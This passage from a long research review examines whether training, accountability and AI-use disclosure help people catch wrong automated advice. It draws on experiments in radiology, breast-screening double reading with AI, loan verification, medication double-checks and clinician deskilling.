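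Familiarity with chatbots could also explain the gap between the cadets and the public, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Military life may also have accustomed the cadets to quick decisions. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI and trust in AI, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't measured. Knowledge of AI didn't predict who would follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against AI teaching as the cause.

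The cadets did respond sensibly to information about testing, changing their answer in 8.5% of rounds when they heard that the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The distinction didn't help the cadets in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were equally accurate, but elsewhere it is useful to ask how well a system has been tested. Neither group treated the AI and the human analyst very differently, which fits the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that people follow wrong information from any source.

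West Point could find out whether its AI classes work by randomly assigning cadets to take them this term or next, and testing all the cadets between the two terms.

In medicine, "training" can also mean clinical training. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians and trainees four real case files each and asked whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. For two of the files, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, the trainees made the right decision in none of four cases and the fully trained clinicians in four of six. When it was right, the trainees did slightly better, making the right decision in 11 of 16 cases, compared with 9 of 16 for the fully trained clinicians.

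This interaction between training and the AI's correctness was statistically significant (P = 0.031), but it rests on ten decisions with wrong advice. Six of the ten concerned a single child, and the researchers had failed to remove from the file a sentence saying that the child had autism. The analysis also treated decisions by the same person as independent.

The trained group had completed their medical training, and none of the participants had any formal education in AI. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training for clinicians, but their experiment did not test it. If the result holds up, it suggests that knowing how to recognise autism protects people from bad advice about autism. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' results for senior radiology trainees suggest something similar, since those trainees also had more professional training rather than more training in AI.

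### Accountability and pay

An institution can also give people a reason to check automated advice by holding them accountable for their performance. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment with the simulated flying task, students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who did not.

What people are held accountable for affects how much they rely on automated advice. A radiologist who expects blame for every missed cancer and every needless recall has good reason to study the image. If she expects blame only when she overrules the software and turns out to be wrong, her safest course is to agree with it. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment had this kind of legal worry.

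Paying people has had a weaker effect. In the film-trivia experiments, payments worked partly by making people consult the AI less often. That made sense because the model was nearly always wrong, but it would be a mistake with a system that is right on 98% of images.

Both methods work by getting people to make more effort, so they should help most when people skip checks they could have done. They can't do much for a doctor who has looked carefully and is still unsure, and she may order more tests to protect herself.

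### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments tested people within hours of training them. The longest follow-up in the Berlin series covered 20 faults in about two hours. Students who had received a wrong diagnosis at the start lost trust in the aid, then slowly regained most of it as the aid kept working. Their checking stayed near its highest level throughout. So people can keep checking an aid carefully after their distrust has faded, at least over a couple of hours.

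Two students followed a second wrong diagnosis, both after 20 correct ones rather than five. Two errors are far too few to show that the protection was wearing off. Manzey and colleagues point out that such changes take months or years in real workplaces.

Radiologists may partly relapse into over-trust after training. One who took a course in January might see thousands of correct scores by December, and a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Ordinary experience may not prevent the relapse either. The physicians who treated patients with an invented disease saw every outcome and still trusted the worthless labels.

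A hospital could maintain the effect by planting a few known errors in routine work and telling each person afterwards which ones they had accepted. This would combine practice with feedback on their own decisions and show whether the training had lasted. The hospital would have to correct every planted error before it reached a patient, and keep the errors rare enough for people to keep trusting the system.

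## Experiments on disclosing AI use

Unlike training, disclosing AI use is not meant to make anyone a better judge of the work. A hospital or journal deciding whether to ask for disclosure needs to know whether it helps the next reader check the work better and how it disadvantages the person who discloses. Experimenters have studied the disadvantages much more than the effect on checking.

### Does a label improve checking?

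The most direct test is *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), a study from Strasbourg that used mammograms from 220 women with 95 cancers between them. An AI system and five radiologists first marked suspicious areas with boxes. Four other radiologists then did an informed check, each reading all 220 cases with one first reader's boxes on the screen. They could accept a box, dismiss it or add their own. Counting each breast separately, this made 1,760 double readings. For each case and each second reader, the researchers randomly chose whether the boxes came from the AI or a person, and whether the screen showed which.

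Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 13.6% of all cases when the screen hid the source and in 19.1% when it showed the source (P = 0.029). Many of the cases contained no error to correct. Across the whole study, second readers overturned 213 of the 446 first-reader errors (48%), with each breast counted separately.

The odds of a correct final decision were 1.42 times as high with disclosure (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.78). Since overall accuracy was 83%, this corresponds to accuracy of roughly 80% without disclosure and 85% with it. Disclosure could also have made radiologists more suspicious and led them to overturn some correct readings, but if so, the benefit outweighed that harm.

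The label may have helped because the radiologists knew which errors to expect from the AI. Before they started, they had practised on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. No group saw the label without the summary, so the experiment didn't test this explanation. The odds ratio also combines cases labelled as AI with cases labelled as human, so it doesn't show the effect of each label separately.

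The order of readers mattered too.

| | AI read first | Radiologist read first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first reader alone | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| Accuracy after second reader | 80.8% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity after second reader | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Specificity after second reader | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Expected recalls per 1,000 women screened | 208 | 168 |

Second readers overturned wrong AI readings about twice as readily as wrong human ones. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to well-judged scepticism about the AI, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to see. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on coarse, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on harmless masses. A harmless spot flagged by a radiologist presumably looks suspicious to other radiologists too, so a colleague is more likely to agree.

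The extra corrections didn't make up for the AI's extra errors, so an AI followed by a radiologist was less accurate than the average first radiologist working alone. The researchers had set the AI's threshold so that it found about as many cancers as the radiologists did, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms. A different threshold could change the result.

Second readers also dismissed 13 correct AI findings, seven with disclosure and six without. They never dismissed a correct finding from a human first reader. The AI's half of the readings should have contained about 159 correctly marked cancers, so second readers dismissed roughly one in twelve. Most of those dismissed were small masses or faint asymmetries.

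These figures would probably differ in a screening clinic. About 39% of the women had cancer, compared with 0.6% in the screening population the researchers used for their estimates, and radiologists who see cancer that often may check more carefully. There were only four second readers, and they had no earlier mammograms for comparison. At least one author is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent. They imply that first readers were right in 74.7% of readings, when an even mix of the AI and the radiologists should give about 79%. The finding that disclosure helped is therefore more reliable than the estimate of how much it helped.

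Earlier evidence is less favourable to labels. In *Do as AI say*, physicians received chest X-rays with advice written by human experts, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried. This supports the objection by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu that wrong information misleads doctors wherever it comes from. It also shows that people can think less of advice and still be misled by it. A later experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same materials with only correct advice, and physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI.

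Labelling news as AI-generated can make readers more suspicious without making them better at telling true stories from false ones. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes two experiments with more than 4,000 people, in which the label "AI-generated" lowered trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false.

Leaving AI use undisclosed can distract readers from the content. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts judged summaries of research. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for signs of AI, such as the word "delve", and paid less attention to its scientific merit. Disclosure raised their trust and ratings of quality. Many of these experts already favoured disclosure, so they may have taken it as a sign of honesty.

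### What disclosure costs

In most workplaces, people have to disclose their own AI use, and others tend to think less of them for it. The radiologists in Strasbourg did not have to disclose anything themselves because the computer displayed the source.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). The experiments covered professors, managers, analysts, artists and investment funds, and in every experiment people trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who did not. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

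Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

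*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, suggests why disclosure lowers trust. They showed 94 people a letter in which a company director dismissed an employee. Half learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and their average trust in him was 2.38, compared with 2.81 in the other group, a fall of 15%, or a little under half a standard deviation. Those who knew about ChatGPT saw his way of working as less typical, and therefore saw him as less committed and less authentic. If this explains the fall, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Many people would also want a manager to write a dismissal letter personally, so the result may not apply to a spreadsheet.

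Colleagues and patients can also think less of doctors who disclose using AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians to rate a fictional doctor's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average was 5.93 when the description did not mention AI, 4.99 when the doctor used AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main decision tool. The same clinicians considered AI useful for accurate assessments.

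In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathic, even when the AI only did administrative work. The differences were small. For example, the competence rating fell from 3.85 to 3.71 for administrative AI and to 3.66 for diagnostic AI.

Some of this penalty may be deserved. A clinician who hears that a colleague relies mainly on a chatbot has reason to worry about commission errors, and the description gave no sign that the doctor could catch them. Vignettes like these combine judgements about using AI with judgements about disclosing it.

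In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) tested whether people would punish AI users even when the work contained no errors. Workers counted emojis in five pictures, and some could look up an AI's answer, which was always right. The researchers then selected workers who had answered everything correctly and earned a £1 bonus. A separate group of 491 people in the UK each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on reducing a worker's bonus by five pence for each penny spent.

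On average, the punishers destroyed 36% of the bonus of workers who had used AI on all five pictures, and about 10% of the bonus of workers who had not used it. The punishment rose with each additional use. Since every answer was correct, the punishers can't have been reacting to bad work. They may have felt that the workers hadn't earned the money, which is a more natural reaction when the task is counting emojis than when it is diagnosing cancer.

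The researchers told the punishers either how often a worker had actually used AI or how often the worker claimed to have used it. Punishers destroyed 11.5% of the bonus when a worker claimed not to have used AI, compared with 9.7% when they knew the worker had not used it. They destroyed 32% when a worker admitted to using AI on every picture, compared with 36% when they knew the worker had done so. Punishers seem to have doubted denials slightly and given a little credit for admissions. Workers could not stay silent about their AI use, which is what people usually do when they want to conceal it.

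### Where AI use is normal

The penalty may depend on who is judging. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, asked 447 Microsoft software engineers to review four pieces of code each. A sentence above the code stated whether the author had used AI to help generate it. The researchers randomly assigned both this sentence and the author's job title.

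In Butler and colleagues' experiment at Microsoft, a sentence disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on engineers' ratings of the code or its author. The engineers did rate the same code as worse when it was attributed to a junior colleague. Almost all of them (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers there rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, but the penalty came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. The Microsoft result rules out an average penalty of that size.

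The Microsoft experiment does not rule out a penalty for disclosing AI use compared with saying nothing, because it compared disclosure with an explicit denial. Schilke and Reimann compared disclosure with silence. Nearly all the engineers at Microsoft use AI, so they may not have believed a colleague who denied using it. If so, they would have assumed AI use in both conditions. Some may also have missed the statement about AI use. Among reviews with written feedback, only 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the work was labelled as made with it, compared with 7 of 236 when the work was labelled as made without it.

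The engineers also left no more comments on code with the AI label. So the disclosure didn't hurt the author, but it doesn't seem to have prompted more checking either. The number of comments is a crude measure, because an engineer can find a serious bug and leave only one. The researchers had planted bugs in three of the four pieces of code, and the number of these that the engineers found under each label would have been a more useful measure.

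AI reviewers may react similarly. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no penalty for research papers that disclosed AI assistance, but every AI reviewer gave lower ratings to papers supposedly produced entirely by AI. We don't know how far any of these results apply elsewhere. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) notes that the studies it cites on disclosure and trust used only American, Dutch and British samples.

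### How much detail to give

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line and detailed disclosures of AI use in short news articles on politics and lifestyle. All participants first read four articles with no disclosure. One group then saw a line such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other saw a paragraph that described what the AI had done, confirmed that a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

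| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article (out of 15) | 10.26 | 10.43 | 9.94 |
| Would subscribe to the outlet | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Checked the source, per article | 31% | 42% | 46% |

Only the detailed disclosure lowered trust, and the drop was significant only for lifestyle articles. Yet 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed version. Of the 11 who preferred a one-line disclosure, eight suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail.

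The rise in source-checking is encouraging, but the order of the articles may explain part of it. Readers had to spend a token to see a source and believed their tokens were limited, so they may have saved them at the beginning, when there were no disclosures, and spent them later. Some said they had spent a token because they had reached the last article. Curiosity about the topic was also a more common reason for checking than doubt.

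The two versions differed in content as well as length. When AI had made only small changes, the single line said that a tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed version said that AI had helped with structure, language and fact-checking, which sounds like a much larger role. Readers who trusted the article less after learning this may have been responding sensibly. If so, a news outlet that chose the single line to protect its readers' trust would be withholding relevant information from them.

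The two groups had only 16 and 18 people, so the subscription figures depend on a few people's decisions. The researchers excluded six of the original 40 participants for not noticing or reading a disclosure, even though the instructions told them to read it. Ordinary readers, who get no such instructions, would presumably miss disclosures more often.

The most useful details for checking are those that help someone find a mistake, such as which cases in a legal brief came from AI. The Strasbourg radiologists had this kind of information because they knew how their AI tended to fail. The detailed notices for lightly edited articles included a statement that the newspaper is committed to "responsible innovation", which gives a reader nothing to check.

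### The incentive to stay silent

All of this assumes that people disclose, and the penalty gives them a reason not to. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) sets out a simple model of a researcher's choice. Let s be the reputation she would lose if readers were certain she had used AI, and r the probability that readers assign to this when she says nothing. Silence costs her rs, plus a personal cost b for withholding the truth, such as a guilty conscience. For a researcher working alone, disclosure costs the full s, so she discloses only if:

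b > s(1 − r)

Suppose an author who used AI would lose 20 points of reputation by disclosing it, and readers think there is a 30% chance that a silent author used AI. She will disclose only if hiding it would bother her by more than 14 points. If readers were 90% sure that silent authors had used AI, she would disclose if hiding it bothered her by more than two points. Disclosure can therefore spread once it is common, because readers then suspect authors who stay silent. But when few people disclose, readers can infer little from silence, and each author has a good reason to keep quiet. The model is incomplete. It also predicts that papers with disclosures will have more authors on average, but in the raw data solo authors disclose most often.

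The model leaves out the risk that someone exposes her. The punishment experiment gives a rough idea of how large that risk must be for honesty to pay. A worker who used AI on all five pictures lost about 32 pence by admitting it, while one who claimed not to have used it lost 11.5 pence. If an exposed liar lost 36 pence, as workers whose heavy use was visible did, lying would pay unless the chance of exposure was above 86%. She would probably lose more, but even if she lost the whole £1, lying would pay whenever the chance of exposure was below about 24%.

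Heavy users have the strongest reason to hide their AI use, because punishment rose with the amount of use. Clinicians were harshest towards the doctor who used AI as the main tool. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) adds that disclosure does a scholar little harm for minor work but a great deal for work that might establish her reputation. It also describes how honest people can disclose too little. A scholar who developed an argument with a chatbot and then rewrote the text may come to see the chatbot's part as scaffolding she has since removed. Or she may choose a vague phrase such as "minimal editorial support".

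Labels can be misleading when heavy users of AI disclose it less often than light users. For example, a journal might receive 100 papers, of which 40 used AI lightly and 20 used it heavily. If half of the light users but only a tenth of the heavy users disclose it, 18 of the 20 papers that used AI heavily will have no label.

| | Papers | Heavy AI use | Share with heavy AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
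| AI use disclosed | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Nothing disclosed | 78 | 18 | 23% |

In a hypothetical example, an editor who gives extra checks only to papers that disclose AI use misses 18 of the 20 that relied heavily on it. She is also checking the wrong group, because papers without a disclosure are more than twice as likely to have used AI heavily. The same thing happens whenever heavy users are sufficiently less willing to disclose than light users. A court that orders lawyers to disclose AI use has the same problem if it can't detect those who ignore the order.

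The Microsoft result suggests that making AI use more acceptable would reduce the penalty. However, labels become less useful as AI use becomes universal. If 98% of engineers use AI, a label that only discloses AI use can't help a reviewer decide which code to examine first, so it would have to describe what the AI did.

Institutions can avoid the incentive problem when they can use software to record the source automatically, as the researchers did in Strasbourg. A hospital knows which images its AI has scored, and can tell the second reader without relying on a colleague's honesty. A journal usually can't see how an author wrote a paper, but it can check the claims, code and data of every submission for problems such as invented results, whether or not the author admits to using AI. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* suggests using AI reviewers for these checks rather than for rating papers.

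## Second readers in working practice

In breast-screening services, two people read every mammogram, whether or not anyone admits that a reading might need checking. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service* reports that Scotland has done this since screening began there in 1990, which makes double reading one of the longest-running second opinions in any institution. Services record both readers' decisions and later learn which women had cancer, so we can see what each step adds.

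### How double reading and arbitration work

In breast screening in England, the first reader studies a woman's images, usually alongside her previous mammograms, and decides whether to clear her or recall her for tests. A second reader then does the same. If both clear her, she gets a normal result. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel arbitrates. NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance also allows services to arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, which is useful where recall rates are high. Anyone who arbitrates alone has to read at least 5,000 cases a year and work in the clinics that examine recalled women, where arbitrators find out which suspicions were right.

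The second reader can find cancers that the first missed, but the arbitrator can't find cancers that both missed, because women whom both readers cleared don't normally go to arbitration. The arbitrator can only overturn recalls, which spares healthy women but risks sending home some who have cancer.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured the second reader's contribution in 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers, who could not see those decisions, recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. Only about one in seven of these extra recalls found a cancer, compared with about one in five of the first readers' recalls.

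Arbitration can remove many of the false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging reports that among 805,206 women at 33 English centres, double reading with arbitration produced fewer recalls than the first reader alone would have made, and found more cancers. But the extra cancers may matter less than the others. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, point out that cancers found only by the second reader tended to be smaller and of lower grade, and some might never have harmed the woman.

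English services don't have to keep the second reading independent. The screening software can replace the first reader's decision with the word "Entered", but this setting is optional. Cooper and colleagues studied 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres and found that the second reader couldn't see the first decision for only 34% of them. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending for the first time, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if she could see that decision and 69.8% if she couldn't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time either way.

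Seeing the first decision made second readers more likely to repeat a recall, but no more likely to repeat a clearance. Repeating a recall does harm at centres that arbitrate only disagreements, because a woman recalled by both readers goes straight to the clinic without an arbitrator looking at her images. After arbitration, centres recalled 4.16% of women when the second reader could see the first decision and 3.96% when the second reader could not. The share of women with a detected cancer hardly differed (0.86% and 0.88%).

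Part of the gap in recalls probably has a cause other than copying, because first readers, who had no earlier decision to copy, also recalled fewer women when the second reader would not see their decision. But six centres that used both settings showed a similar difference in recalls.

### Replacing the second reader with AI

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could do the second reading. They used records, mainly from 2016, of 50,000 women from two London centres. They left out the 8.7% of women whose images Google's AI system could not process, for example because of breast implants, and a few others with incomplete records.

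For the remaining 45,602 women, the study compared two arrangements, one using both human readers' original decisions and the other replacing the second reader's decision with the AI's. Each centre's rules determined which cases needed arbitration. Working in pairs, 22 experienced readers arbitrated all 8,732 cases. Each pair looked at the images first, then saw the earlier decisions and any areas the AI had marked. The first reader and the AI had judged independently, as in a hybrid confirmation tree, but the arbitrators made an informed check.

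The researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the screen, including interval cancers, which come to light between screens, and cancers found at the next screening round. Many of these would have been hard to see on the original images, which is why sensitivity was only about 50% in both arrangements. The table gives the number of women recalled before and after arbitration, calculated from the published percentages. The "before" figure includes every woman whom at least one of the two readers wanted to recall.

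| | Two people: before → after | Person and AI: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 → 326 | 349 → 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 → 8 | 44 → 12 |
| Cancers found at the next round (235) | 30 → 13 | 80 → 19 |
| Healthy women (44,879) | about 3,900 → 1,570 | about 5,300 → 1,440 |

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two people, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The AI arrangement was therefore non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance, here five percentage points. The result was well within that margin, which is generous for specificity because a five-point drop would mean over 2,200 extra recalls of healthy women, more than the 1,570 recalled in the all-human arrangement.

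Arbitration removed most of the AI's errors but also most of its benefits. When the AI was paired with the first reader, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. It also cut the share of interval cancers recalled from 32.4% to 8.8%. Before arbitration, the AI and the first reader together identified 70 more cancers than two human readers did. After arbitration, the difference was nine, which could be due to chance.

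Some of the 60 cancers that the arbitrators dismissed might not have been diagnosed early even after a recall. Warren and colleagues looked at 93 cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed, and knew the location of 84. In 36 of these, the AI had marked only the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw healthy tissue inside the box had good reason to reject it, and further tests might have missed the cancer too. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer. The remaining 24 had a mixture of right and wrong marks, or a second cancer that the AI had missed.

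The arbitrators also had information that the AI lacked. Three-quarters of the women whose cancers were dismissed had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. A spot that hasn't changed in three years is usually harmless, so comparing the images is sensible even though it sometimes misleads. Healthy women made up 93% of the cases that reached arbitration, so arbitrators who always deferred to the AI would have recalled thousands of them.

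*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in eye screening. The study combined an AI's readings of 6,904 photographs with those of one specialist, and settled disagreements with a second specialist's earlier answer. For diabetic eye disease, this corrected at least 90% of the AI's false alarms but only about half of the cases it missed. Both specialists have to be right to overrule the AI, and although they rarely see disease in a healthy eye, they often overlook the same faint signs as the AI. The AI's maker employs two of the four authors, and the specialists' answers helped determine which diagnoses counted as correct.

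At the two London centres, replacing the second reader with AI would have cut screen readings by 46%, after allowing for the women whose images still needed two people. But arbitrations would have risen by 142% at one centre, from 891 to 2,158, and by 22% at the other, from 2,558 to 3,125. The first centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the AI disagreed with the first reader far more often than the human second reader had. The second centre already arbitrated every recall, so it had less room for an increase.

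Some of the new disagreements may simply reflect the AI's greater independence, since it had no access to the first reader's decision. The second human readers at both centres could see that decision, according to a companion study of five services, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026).

Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as much staff time as five ordinary readings, and estimate total savings of 36% and 44% at the two centres. The saving appears to be only about a third at each centre when calculated from their published counts. Kelly and colleagues make the same assumption and estimate a 32% saving across the five services. A centre that lets radiographers read but not arbitrate would save less of its scarcest staff time than these figures suggest.

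**Limits.** The study used historical records, so no decision affected a patient. The arbitrators knew which cases involved the AI, and only one of the 22 had used such a tool before. Google built the system and Google staff co-wrote the study, although the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a public body, funded the work.

In 2023, Kelly and colleagues ran the system live but silently on 9,266 cases at two London services, and found a problem that had not appeared with the old records. At first the system flagged 11% of women at one service and 12% at the other, while human first readers recalled 4% and 5%. The team had set the threshold with older data, and the newer images produced higher scores. They changed the threshold after about two weeks. If the AI had been a working second reader, arbitrators would have had many extra cases to review in the meantime.

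### Letting AI decide who gets a second reader

The Swedish trial that Sánchez contrasts with the laboratory evidence used AI to decide which women needed a second human reader, instead of giving it a vote. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard double reading without AI. The software scored each examination in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, roughly the riskiest tenth.

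All readers in the AI group could see the score while they read. The software also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more, but Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that readers were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously harmless. Second readers in both groups could see the first reader's assessment. The trial therefore tested AI as an adviser and can't show how well independent second opinions work.

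This was deliberate. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues say in the trial's first report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, that they wanted "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to miss a cancer. If the scores are good, a reader who is influenced by them will make better decisions on average.

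Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, because they show what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening was therefore non-inferior on this measure, but the trial doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers.

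The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the calculation counts every extra cancer found at screening as a success. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within two years. They may have been slower-growing tumours caught early, or tumours that would never have caused harm. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to 78.4%.

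The kinds of cancer found offer some reassurance. Hernström and colleagues found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group and no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind least likely to spread. Longer follow-up would show whether finding these cancers early saves lives.

The radiologists did not follow the AI blindly. The software placed 490 of the first 39,996 women in the AI group in the top risk category. Radiologists recalled only 189 of them, despite the instruction, and 136 of those had cancer. Omission errors are harder to assess, because the overall results don't show how many interval cancers received a low score and a quick look from a single reader.

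The trial involved one reading centre, one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have nevertheless started using AI in screening. They have better evidence for doing so than most institutions have for second opinions, AI-use disclosure or training.

### Checks on loans and medicines

In most workplaces it is hard to tell what a human reviewer adds, because people review the cases that already look doubtful. If reviewed loans default more often, that may only show that the lender picked risky ones to review. Researchers could avoid this problem at LendingClub, an American online lender, because it also selected some borrowers for verification at random.

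*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses the company's loan data from 2007 to 2020 to compare borrowers with identical credit profiles, some of whom staff had verified after an algorithm set their interest rate. Verified borrowers ended up with significantly higher rates. These rate changes also predicted defaults better than the algorithm's rate did alone. Higher rates can themselves cause defaults by making loans harder to repay, so the researchers used a 2016 disruption to the company's funding to separate the two effects. They conclude that staff had mostly recognised risks that the algorithm missed.

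If this is right, an informed check can add something even when the reviewer has seen the machine's answer. The reviewers probably had information that the algorithm lacked, although Woo and colleagues believe they had the same information and interpreted it differently. An article from Harvard says that LendingClub's staff contacted employers to confirm that applicants had the jobs they claimed. It also cites a 2010 case study in which half of the pre-approved borrowers who needed verification dropped out because they didn't respond. Those who remained may have differed from the unverified borrowers, even if the original selection was random.

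Predictions that are more accurate for the lender do not always lead to better decisions for the borrower. Woo and colleagues think some of the rate increases were precautionary. A reviewer who expects blame for a default, but not for an overpriced loan, has reason to raise the rate whenever she is unsure, and borrowers who would have repaid anyway then pay more.

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) sent observers to watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. A reviewer then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

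Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Only 36 (1%) got an independent one. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the dose the first had calculated. The other 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. A manager who looked only for two signatures would have concluded that nurses nearly always followed the policy.

These informed checks had no clear benefit. Where the policy required a double-check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with one as without (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a modest benefit remains possible. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether those work better.

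Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. The odds of an error in these doses were 0.71 times the odds in doses that only one nurse checked. A nurse who asks for help because something looks odd may get a more careful check than one who needs a signature. But nurses who ask may be more careful in general, so the check may not explain the difference.

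### Whether reviewers keep their skill

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors keep the unaided skill that independent second opinions depend on. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel.

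The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. The *International AI Safety Report* appears to describe this result as a 6% fall.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, replied that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, had risen from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with a heavier workload may have been more tired or spent less time on each patient. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

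Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have changed a habit, searching the screen less actively because they had become used to a prompt. A hospital could test this by taking the AI away for several weeks and seeing whether detection recovers. If it does, regular sessions without AI might be enough to protect doctors' skills.

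None of this means patients are worse off while the AI is running. Sánchez lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas where randomised trials give the strongest evidence that AI helps. The danger, as Bainbridge described, is that the machine will fail when its operator is out of practice.

The Swedish trial happened to include some protection against this. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read with AI, so they kept practising unaided. If working with AI had weakened their skills, the control group's results would have been worse, making the AI look better than it was. Without AI, the radiologists found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the usual rate before the trial, so there is little sign that this happened. Radiologists at a clinic that uses AI for every woman would lose this practice, and Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow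 with time.

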